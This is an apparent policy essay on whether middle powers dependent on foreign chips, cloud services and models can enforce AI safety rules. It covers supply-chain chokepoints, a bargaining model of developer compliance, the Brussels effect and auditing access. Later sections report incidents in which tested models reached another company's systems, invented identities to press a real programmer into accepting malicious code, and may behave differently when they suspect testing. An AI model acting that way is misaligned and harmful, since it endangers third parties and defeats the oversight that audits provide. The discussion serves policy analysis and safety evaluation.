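# Can middle powers enforce AI safety rules while depending on foreign compute and models?

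## What middle powers depend on, and what a chokepoint is

Writers on AI policy use "middle power" for a state that has real economic or diplomatic weight but hosts no developer of the most advanced AI models. The term covers Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and the countries of the European Union, but not the United States or China. Middle powers buy or rent most of their advanced AI from American companies and, increasingly, from Chinese ones. Many are also writing safety rules for it, such as requirements to test models and report accidents, and bans on certain uses. It is far from clear that a state can make a foreign company obey such rules when its own firms, hospitals and ministries rely on what that company and its government agree to supply.

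Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is, and writers on AI use the term more narrowly. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, define the group by position rather than wealth. A middle power hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate the creation of frontier models, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some control over how developers deploy them. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Schwab and colleagues take their cut-off from a Californian law, which sets it at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. France and Canada are harder to classify because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but outside estimates put both companies below the cut-off. The EU, which legislates on AI as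 a bloc, counts as one of the twenty jurisdictions.

### From the lithography machine to the model

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", which is supplied by specialised chips in data centres. They need compute both to train a model and to run it afterwards to get answers or actions, which is called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the ingredient governments can control most easily. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and sellers can withhold, and very few firms can make them. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to restrict because they are easy to copy.

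The supply chain starts with ASML, a Dutch company that makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Its customers include TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all design chips and send the designs to TSMC. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC also essentially controls the capacity for the next step, advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

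AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and expensive type that feeds data to the processor. Three firms make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. It has lately been the scarcest part of the chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reported in May that all three firms had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of leading-edge processor wafers, which also go into phones and ordinary computers. A middle power that wanted to build its own AI chip might therefore outbid another buyer for wafers, but would still have to wait behind these four American companies for memory.

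The supply chain is mostly American from chip design onwards. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, and Google's supplied the second-largest share. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, accounted for roughly 6% of the chips sold that year.

Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. They rent from cloud companies, as do most governments and businesses abroad. Amazon had 26% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by Haranas (2026) in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, had 4%. Those figures cover all cloud services, and ownership of AI chips is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google,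 Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024.

Middle powers also depend on foreign frontier models, since by definition they produce none of their own. "Notable" models are a looser category. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a count by South Korea's science ministry that credits the United States with 59 of them in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight. Brookings adds that the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones.

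Countries at each end of the chain therefore depend on each other. The early steps pass through the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and whether a position like ASML's gives its home government bargaining power is a separate question. But the cloud services and models that hospitals and ministries use come from the United States and China.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

The United States and China are often said to hold about 90% of the compute behind frontier AI. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for this figure. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects, in turn cites a June 2025 note by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI. The note reported that in May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance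 and China 15%, which together make about 90%. (GPUs are the graphics processors from which most AI chips descend.)

The original claim is narrower than the later wording. Epoch AI counted large clusters by the country they were in and did not try to isolate the compute that trains or runs frontier models. Its database covered only 10–20% of global cluster performance as of March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* page. Epoch AI thought the overall distribution was still broadly representative, but it has since retired the dataset. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used the data but treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

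A newer estimate, made by Epoch AI in October 2026, uses customs records to trace where AI chips have gone since 2022. It puts 72% of the compute in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, nearly double what the older figure implied. China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total compute through 2025, but the range is very wide. Together, the two countries seem to have between 80% and 90% of the compute. Both methods put the American share close to three-quarters, and for most middle powers that share matters more than China's.

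Even the 18% overstates what the rest of the world controls, because a company in one country can control a cluster in another. Abu Dhabi's "Sovereign AI Cloud", listed at $3.54 billion in the CNAS index, runs as an Oracle service on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects that CNAS tracks disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a government that builds its own data centre to escape American cloud companies shifts its dependence to another layer of American technology. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose, however, from 31% to 37% between April and the summer of 2026.

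*The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, agrees that near-monopolies at each layer put full independence out of reach for practically every state, but argues that states outside the US–China contest can get AI good enough for their strategic purposes without developing frontier models at home. That may well be true of using AI. Policing frontier models is harder, because good-enough substitutes don't give a state access to the models it is worried about.

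### Hubs, chokepoints and panopticons

The standard theory of such positions predates today's AI industry. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out to explain why globalisation gave a few states new means of coercion, when many liberals had expected it to spread power among many actors. It treats firms and institutions as nodes in a network and the dealings between them as links. A newcomer usually gains most by linking to the node that already has the most links, as a bank does when it joins the messaging system that other banks use. Each such choice makes that node more attractive to the next newcomer, so over time a few nodes become hubs through which the rest of the network connects. This happens without anyone planning it, and it is hard to undo because a member who leaves alone loses its links to everyone who stays.

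A state that can control a hub gains two powers. It can gather information about people far outside its borders, because so much traffic passes through the hub. This is called the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a single guard could watch every cell. The state can also shut an adversary out of the network, which is called the chokepoint effect. More generally, a chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few actors control and that users cannot quickly replace or route around.

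As Farrell summarises the argument, a state with a hub on its soil also needs effective jurisdiction over the hub and suitable domestic institutions and norms, meaning laws and agencies that let officials compel the firms involved and a political culture that tolerates it. Farrell and Newman tested this on two networks where the conditions varied. One was SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After 2001 the US Treasury used its records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. The other was the internet, where the US had a panopticon but much less of a chokepoint. The big platforms were American and American agencies drew heavily on their data, but Washington had much weaker legal tools for shutting foreigners out of them, and less inclination to try.

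Advanced chips meet both conditions. The United States has broadly restricted their export to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them to Nvidia's China-market H20 chip in April 2025 and partly relaxed them later that year. The Commerce Department's working licensing system is the required institution. US jurisdiction extends beyond the country's borders because, as Brookings notes, "foreign direct product" rules cover some chipmaking equipment that companies make abroad with American technology.

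Hosted models also create something like a panopticon. In September 2025 the American developer Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations, and attributed the group to the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski recount the episode in detail. Anthropic could see the spying because it monitored the systems the model ran on. Any government with the legal power to demand records from such monitoring could learn a lot about how foreigners use the model.

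Farrell and Newman's *Introducing a New Paper on Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) distinguishes older sanctions, which relied on a country's ability to keep outsiders from its own market, from newer ones, which cut a target off from a network that everyone needs. A middle power that threatens to bar a foreign AI developer from its market unless the developer follows its safety rules is using the older kind. The state that hosts the developer can respond with the newer kind. The relative strength of the two threats depends on how much each side loses and for how long.

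### Sensitivity and vulnerability

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) supplies the terms for that comparison. Sensitivity is how much and how quickly a change abroad hurts a country before it changes its policies. Vulnerability is how much the change still hurts after the country has done what it can to adjust. For example, two countries that import the same share of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is far more vulnerable.

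The 2025 memory market is an example of sensitivity. The companies that make HBM also make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and the rush for AI chips drove up prices in all of those industries, as Epoch AI describes. This immediately affected countries with large car industries. Their manufacturers could pay more, wait, or redesign around the shortage, which is painful but doesn't put them out of business.

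Japan's Noetra project is closer to vulnerability. Noetra is a publicly backed effort, with investment from 44 companies and organisations, to develop Japanese models for robots and industry. Its planned cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which Brookings points out leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction. If Washington refused the export licences, switching to AMD or Google would not remove that exposure, since both are American. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and relying on it would make Japan dependent on China. Japan could support its own chip venture, Rapidus, but that is an option for later years. Most of the loss would therefore remain whatever policy Tokyo adopted.

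How quickly a cut-off hurts depends on what the supplier withholds. Chips that a country already has keep working, and Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. An embargo on new chips would therefore take effect slowly, unless manufacturers build in the remote controls that Sastry and colleagues list among possible policy tools. A hosted model, however, can stop working the day the supplier withdraws access. A government planning to confront a supplier would have years to prepare for losing new chips, but perhaps no time to prepare for losing a hosted model.

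### Where AI fits the theory badly

The hubs of the AI economy are a handful of private firms that compete with one another. SWIFT is also privately owned, by its member banks, but it is a utility with one job, while AI companies have products to sell, safety policies of their own and reasons to please or resist several governments at once. They have also displaced the state as owners of the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that industry's share of AI supercomputing rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. When a government acts through such a firm, the result depends partly on the firm's circumstances. The American order of June 2026 on two Anthropic models applied to foreigners, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody.

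A more basic mismatch is that in Farrell and Newman's cases, states use the hub against someone else, such as an Iranian bank or a terrorist cell, while a middle power enforcing AI safety rules wants to discipline the hub itself. To do that, it has to threaten the company it depends on, and that company's government may treat the threat as its own concern.

Open-weight models also strain the theory. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough compute can run the model without permission. Meta's Llama family underlies 14 of the 25 national model projects in the CNAS index that name their base model, and neither Meta nor Washington could now take those copies back. They could withhold the next version, and the copies still need chips to run on, so the chokepoint is weaker but still exists. Middle-power governments tend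 to welcome this lasting access as insurance, with some reason, but it also limits their own regulators. If an inspector in Seoul or Brussels finds a dangerous flaw in a published model, no fine or sales ban will remove the copies already in circulation.

### Three acts of enforcement and two kinds of rule

Enforcement can mean auditing, restricting or penalising. Auditing means finding out whether a developer is following a rule, by reading its documents, questioning its staff or testing its models. Restricting means stopping a model's supply or use, or putting conditions on it. The strongest restriction is withdrawing market access, which is permission to sell in the territory at all. Penalising means punishing a breach, usually with a fine. A state may be able to do one of these but not the others. For example, an institute that tests models by agreement with their developers can audit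 without any power to restrict, and a ministry may be able to ban a model it cannot examine.

A state's options also depend on the kind of rule. Some rules govern how people use a model inside the state's territory, such as whether a bank may let it decide on loans or whether a chatbot may produce sexual images of children. Others govern how a company trains a model and uses it internally in a laboratory abroad.

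| | Rule on use inside the territory | Rule on training and use in a laboratory abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Test the product as local customers receive it | Examine training records, internal test results or an unreleased model |
| Restrict | Block a feature, or bar the model from hospitals | Order the company to halt a training run |
| Penalise | Fine the seller or the local user for harm done in the country | Fine the company for a breach that no local customer ever saw |

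A state can do most of what is in the middle column at home, with its own courts and inspectors. For the right-hand column, it needs the developer or the host government to cooperate, either willingly or under a large enough threat. States usually link the two by making good conduct in the laboratory a condition of sale, as the EU's AI Act does for the most capable general-purpose models.

Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found that none outside the EU had a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered a system's uses nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings. These states are short of the institutions Farrell and Newman describe, as well as the hubs.

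Schwab and colleagues describe the case made by one critic, Anton Leicht, that middle powers should accept this division of labour. He argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, the conditions that once let European technology rules spread abroad have gone, and the practical work lies in governing how people deploy AI. His account of where the power lies is hard to dispute, but rules on use do not cover everything a middle power has reason to fear. Training fixes much of what a model can do, including whether it can produce those images of children, and its abilities carry over to every product built on it. Some harm also happens before a product exists. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its most capable models had obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of another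 company, Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. A rule about how customers use a model would not have covered this in-house testing.

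## When a foreign developer will obey a dependent state

A state that requires foreign developers to follow safety rules in their laboratories as a condition of sale is relying on their wanting access to its market. But a developer could also break the rules and keep selling, or stop selling there. Its choice depends on how much the market is worth, how much compliance would cost and how likely it thinks a penalty is. A simple bargaining model makes the comparison between these options explicit.

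### The developer's choice

A foreign developer makes a yearly profit of M in the country, before the yearly cost C of complying with the rule. If it breaches the rule, the state imposes a penalty S with probability p. The developer therefore earns M − C if it complies, M − pS on average if it defies the rule, and nothing if it leaves the country. It will comply only if C is less than both the expected penalty, pS, and the profit, M.

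In an invented example, a developer earns $500m a year in the country and has a worldwide turnover of $60bn. The penalty is 3% of that turnover, or $1.8bn, which is the EU AI Act's usual ceiling for providers of general-purpose models.

| Cost of the rule | Chance of penalty | Profit if it complies | Expected profit if it defies | Profit if it leaves | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | 10% | $450m | $320m | 0 | Comply |
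| $300m | 10% | $200m | $320m | 0 | Defy |
| $300m | 20% | $200m | $140m | 0 | Comply |
| $600m | 10% | −$100m | $320m | 0 | Defy |
| $600m | 50% | −$100m | −$400m | 0 | Leave |

At a 10% chance of a penalty, the developer expects to lose $180m by defying a rule, so it obeys the $50m rule and ignores the $300m one. The state can get the $300m rule obeyed by raising p above about 17% (300 divided by 1,800). It can never get the $600m rule obeyed, because complying would cost the developer more than the market is worth. The developer defies that rule while p is below about 28% and leaves the market once p is higher.

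Small countries have little leverage in this model because much of the cost of complying is fixed, while the developer's profit grows with the number of customers. A safety report, for example, takes about as much work for five million customers as for 450 million. If the developer earned only $40m a year in the country, even the $50m rule would fail. This is the basic reason for countries to pool their markets.

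A regulator also has to guess at C. For the original AI Act proposal of 2021, the European Commission put the added cost at 6–10% of investment in a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants. An earlier study it had commissioned found up to 17%, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The Commission called its own figure a theoretical maximum because it assumed firms were doing none of the required work already. Neither estimate covers frontier models, whose developers know far more about the cost than any ministry and have an obvious reason to exaggerate it.

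### Why the state may not enforce

A state can write S into law, but p depends on whether the developer expects the state to enforce that law. Enforcement benefits the state only if the harm it averts, H, exceeds the losses the state expects from the supplier leaving and from retaliation by the supplier's home government.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that enforcement would avert $1bn of harm and retaliation would cost the country $5bn, ignoring the risk that the developer leaves. If retaliation is more than 20% likely, the expected loss exceeds $1bn and the dependent state will not enforce, so the supplier state never has to carry out its threat. The developer can do the same calculation and will conclude that p is zero and that it will keep the full $500m if it defies any rule. It will then defy even the $50m rule, although a 3% chance of a penalty would have been enough to make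 it comply.

Real retaliation may not be so indiscriminate. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, expects developers to call on the American government when a European requirement becomes burdensome. If he is right, the risk of retaliation rises with C. A developer would gain at most $50m by escaping the cheap rule, and may well prefer to save its favours in Washington for something larger. Only cheap rules would then survive. The bleaker result requires a supplier government that objects to foreign enforcement as such. There is some sign of that too. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* reports that the American commerce secretary has tied tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules generally.

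A state can keep p above zero by giving up its discretion over enforcement. If a court or an independent regulator must act on every serious breach, and has no responsibility for trade, then a threat of tariffs has less effect on the decision. The EU has not gone that far. The AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, is part of the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. Giving up discretion is also risky, because if the supplier state retaliates anyway, the country suffers the full damage.

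The model's treatment of departure is too simple. When a developer leaves, most of the harm its product was causing inside the country ends, so the state gets part of what it wanted. But departure doesn't reduce dangers that arise in the developer's laboratory. If the worry is that an AI model under test will break out and attack other companies' systems, a country that has driven the developer away has lost the service and is still just as exposed.

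### The Brussels effect

The best-known reason for optimism is the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world through the choices of companies. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described it in a 2012 article. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out the conditions for it:

- The jurisdiction has a large market.
- Its institutions can enforce rules, including by shutting out firms that break them.
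- It prefers stricter rules than other countries do.
- It regulates something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go to another financial centre.
- Firms find it impossible, or not worth the money, to keep different standards for different markets. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

The first four let a jurisdiction regulate foreign firms that sell to it. The last spreads its rule worldwide, because a firm that has already changed its product for Europe finds it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere. This is the "de facto" effect. A "de jure" effect may follow when firms that already meet the strict standard press their own governments to impose it on competitors.

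Carmakers' responses to an EU directive on recycling and toxic metals in vehicles depended heavily on M. The directive had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold virtually no cars in the EU, but Korean and Japanese manufacturers sold a lot of cars there and adjusted. Bradford counts only the profit a firm could not make up elsewhere, which may be much less than it currently earns in the country.

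That distinction could matter a lot for AI. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article on the AI Act, describes inelasticity as a producer's limited ability to divert activities away from the regulating market. European consumers cannot move, but a developer can use the chips that serve them to serve customers elsewhere. While memory for AI chips is scarce, a developer with more demand than it has computing capacity to meet could leave a middle-sized country, sell the same capacity elsewhere and lose very little. M would then be close to zero, however large the developer's sales in that country. This effect should weaken as capacity catches up with demand, and it applies less to customers who pay unusually high prices.

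Bradford also assumed that foreign governments could do little about the EU's influence, because they would gain nothing by passing even stricter laws and sanctions could only imperfectly restrain Brussels. In the model, this means the chance of serious retaliation was low. Leicht thinks that chance has risen, because laws like the EU's work best when officials can build compliance routines before politicians take much notice, and Washington now watches closely who regulates its technology companies.

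Before enforcement began, the Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicted that large American firms would stay in the EU and generally comply with the Act, even in their American operations. This de facto effect doesn't require other countries to change their laws, so the fact that few governments have copied the Act is poor evidence against the prediction. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, apart from two laws in Peru that analysts thought lacked proper oversight.

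### Which rules a firm can follow in one country only

Non-divisibility is the condition most in doubt for AI rules. Joel Christoph, who researches AI oversight at Harvard, argued in April 2026 that firms can divide AI compliance in a way that they could not divide data protection. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, made firms rebuild the systems that collect, store and process personal data. They then had no economic reason to run a weaker system for everyone else. An AI model, by contrast, can stay the same in every market while the paperwork varies. A developer can give European customers full risk assessments and give others the minimum. The second set of documents costs little because the developer has already paid for the expensive part, building the model.

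Christoph made an exception for frontier models, where rules on reducing risk might eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in 2025, had already gone further. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers sign to show how they meet the Act's requirements. Iradukunda argued that its safety measures apply to the model throughout, and that customising a model for each market costs so much that the Code becomes the global baseline for those who sign. *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gmeiner, 2026), a master's thesis from Vienna, reaches a similar view and treats non-divisibility as a matter of cost, since firms could build separate models for Europe and America but don't because maintaining two is considerably more expensive than maintaining one.

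Much of this disagreement can be resolved by asking what a particular rule changes. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, is right that a developer can write a report for one regulator and withhold it from the rest, but also thinks documents could spread to other regulators if they were easy to reuse. If the AI Office asked for a standard summary of each safety test, covering the version tested, the testers' access and the methods, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read the same summary and decide whether it was good enough. If every regulator invents its own form, a developer may end up preparing five packages.

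Developers can also easily follow rules on the service in one country and not in others. They can label AI-generated images, check users' ages or switch off a feature based on the customer's location, without changing the underlying model. Some rules even push a firm to vary a product by country when it would rather keep it uniform. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* points out that if the EU made Google publish its search model in full, website owners could use it to manipulate their rankings, and Google might have to keep a separate algorithm for Europe.

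Rules on training are harder to confine to one country, and how hard depends on which stage of training they affect. If a rule bars certain material from the training data, a developer that has already trained its model would have to repeat the most expensive step to make a version without that material, and is unlikely to do so for a market worth $500m a year. If the rule only requires the model to refuse certain requests, some further training or a filter might be enough, and a regional version becomes affordable. The AI Act proposal originally required training data for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". No real dataset meets that standard, so insisting on it could only have led developers to defy the rule or leave the market. France, while chairing the member states' negotiations in early 2022, suggested softening the wording to "the best extent possible".

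Rules on what a developer does inside its laboratory are the hardest to apply in one market only. A developer cannot protect a model's weights from thieves for its European customers alone, and a test required before staff use a model internally cannot be limited to one market either. Christoph's comparison with the GDPR is weak for these rules.

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the most capable models to produce a safety framework, evaluate models before release, submit a report on each model and report serious incidents. The reports are divisible, since a developer can submit them only in the EU. The evaluations are less divisible, because their results apply to the model wherever it is released, even if the developer doesn't publish them. But the developer can still treat the markets differently by releasing the model in America first and finishing the European work later.

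Indivisibility extends a dependent state's rule to the developer's laboratory, but it can also make the rule more expensive to obey. Suppose a safeguard makes a model slightly less useful, and would lose the developer $40m a year in sales if it applied in one country and $700m if it applied worldwide (these numbers are also invented). If the developer can confine the safeguard to that country, it will obey when the expected penalty exceeds $40m. If it can't, obeying would cost more than the country's entire $500m market, so it will refuse. Bradford's product standards mostly avoid this problem because a single production line saves money. Complying with some AI safety rules everywhere will save money in the same way, but a rule that delays a model or removes something customers want becomes more expensive with each additional country where it applies.

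Indivisible rules are also more likely to provoke the supplier state, because they change what its own citizens receive. In a thesis, Gmeiner examines how this applies to free speech. If Congress enacted some of the AI Act's obligations, they would face serious First Amendment objections. But when an American company voluntarily applies the same obligations to its American users, courts cannot intervene, because no American government body has compelled it. Gmeiner concludes that the pressure will end up on Congress. A middle power that gets a model changed worldwide therefore gives American politicians a reason to respond, which a filter limited to its own country would not.

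### Firms that withheld products or threatened to

OpenAI made the best-known threat over AI rules. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply but would cease operating in Europe if it could not. He said there were "technical limits to what's possible" (Fox Business, *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns*). Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". Two days after his threat, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023).

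OpenAI backed down from its threat to leave the EU, but it got much of what it wanted in the rules. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported documents showing that the company had lobbied to weaken the Act. It did not want the law to treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*, the draft that legislators approved that June did not do so, and placed more limited requirements on "foundation models", the most powerful general-purpose systems. The effect of the public threat is hard to tell, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing. Altman was trying to lower C before legislators set it. There was no law yet to obey, so he was not choosing between complying, defying and leaving.

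Meta did carry out its threat in Canada. The Online News Act of 2023 required large platforms that carried news to bargain with publishers over payment. In August of that year Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for Canadian users, and the block was still in place two years later. Google had also threatened to remove news, but in November 2023 it compromised with the government and agreed to pay publishers C$100m a year, less than the draft rules had implied. Meta could hold out at little cost because the law applied only to platforms that carried news, so it could drop the links and keep its Canadian advertising business. The relevant M was therefore Meta's small profit from news, not its total profit in Canada.

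In Europe, firms have more often delayed products than refused outright to release them. Several large technology companies held back features because they were unsure how to comply, according to Tech Policy Press' *Navigating Europe's AI Code of Practice Before the Clock Runs Out*. In June 2024 Apple said it would not launch Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open some functions to rivals. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025 with the law still in force, so Apple had given way or at least found a version it was willing to ship. It continued to withhold a function for controlling an iPhone from a Mac.

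These disputes concerned payment, competition and the general burden of regulation rather than catastrophic risk, and a developer might behave differently if the rule were about keeping its models from helping to make weapons. They do show that firms rarely face the all-or-nothing choice in the model, because they can withdraw one product and keep selling the rest. If a regulator closed the whole market in response, the firm would lose far more than it does by withholding a single feature, and hospitals and businesses would lose the firm's other products that they use.

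A developer can also get round an indivisible rule by withholding its models, as Meta's open-weight models show. In July 2024 the company said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. When it published the first of them that September, the licence gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models. The clause let Meta exclude the EU while releasing the same weights everywhere else, without building a second model for Europe.

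## Auditing models that are held abroad

A regulator can punish only the breaches it knows about, so the chance of a penalty depends on what its inspectors can see. For most frontier models, the evidence is on servers in the United States, and the developer decides who may examine it. A developer can refuse access to a foreign tester as easily as it can withhold a model from European customers, as Meta did.

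### What each level of access reveals

Suppose a developer claims that its new model refuses to help with cyberattacks, that it is unable to break into a company's network, that nobody could cheaply retrain it to drop its refusals, and that no thief could steal it from the laboratory. An auditor needs a different kind of access to check each claim.

| Access | What an auditor can check | What stays hidden |
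|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the product refuses dangerous requests from ordinary customers | What the model could do if someone got past the refusals |
| Interface with safeguards off | How much the model can do, for example in hacking or biology | Whether the developer sells, or uses internally, the same version |
| Model weights | How easily retraining removes the refusals, and what happens inside the model as it answers | How the developer trained the model, and how well its own monitoring works |
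| Internal records and staff | Training, internal use, accidents and security against theft | Whatever the company did not record or its staff will not disclose |

An auditor with only the public interface has the same access as any other customer. That is often enough to check compliance with rules on use, because the auditor tests the same product that local hospitals and banks use and needs no special permission. It is a poor way to measure danger, because a determined attacker may reword a request that the model refused during the audit and get an answer. The developer can also read the auditor's questions, close the account or replace the model overnight.

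Developers protect their models with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. To measure a model's most dangerous capabilities, testers need the developer to switch these off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested American models with classifiers off for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Only the developer can grant this access to a closed model, and testers have to trust that the model they are given is the one the developer will sell.

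An auditor with the weights can test the model without the developer watching, and can retrain a copy to see how quickly its refusals disappear. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, notes that removing refusals is often easy. But the weights do not include the classifiers, account bans and monitoring that protect a closed model, so the auditor would still have to test those on the live service.

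Some claims cannot be checked by testing a model. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian in October 2026 that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). To check this, an auditor would have to read access logs, interview security staff and perhaps attempt a break-in with the company's permission. Auditors would need similar access to check compliance with most rules on laboratory conduct, including duties to report accidents. Without it, foreign governments learn what a company chooses to disclose, as they did when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems.

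### When a model suspects a test

AISI's work in 2026 gives reasons to doubt that a model behaves in tests much as it would elsewhere. Anyone who tests a model's behaviour relies on that assumption.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking exercise and found ten in which a model had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the two models taken offline by the June order, and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. In one it invented identities to press a real programmer into accepting malicious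 code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of harm from any of the runs. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and the developers' classifiers off, and it accepted that its own design had partly enabled the behaviour.

In its October report on the incident, AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, which weakens the defence that the model had treated everything as an exercise. When AISI asked about such an attack separately, the model's answers often described it as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason for the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models are safer if better training explains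 it, but if awareness of testing does, AISI has mostly measured how they act under observation.

Suppose a model would attack in 20% of runs if it believed the situation was real, and never when it suspected a test. If every test convinces the model, an auditor who runs it 40 times will almost certainly see an attack, since the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 7,500. If the model recognizes 90% of the tests, its attack rate in the laboratory falls to 2%, and the auditor has a 45% chance of seeing no attack in 40 runs. Running the test 400 times would probably reveal a few attacks, but the auditor would still underestimate the model's real attack rate by a factor of ten.

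A model's suspicion that it is being tested does less damage to tests of ability. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test. A poor score is less conclusive because the model may have held back. More access also helps. An auditor who can read the model's full written reasoning can look there for signs of suspicion, and one who has the weights can look for them inside the model and try to suppress them. Developers often show ordinary customers only a summary of the reasoning, so a foreign regulator limited to the public interface is the easiest auditor to mislead.

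### Britain's access to American models

AISI has had better access to American models than almost any other foreign body, but it has no legal right to that access. Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in November 2023, and it is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The leading developers voluntarily let it test their models before release (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has a legal power to demand access.

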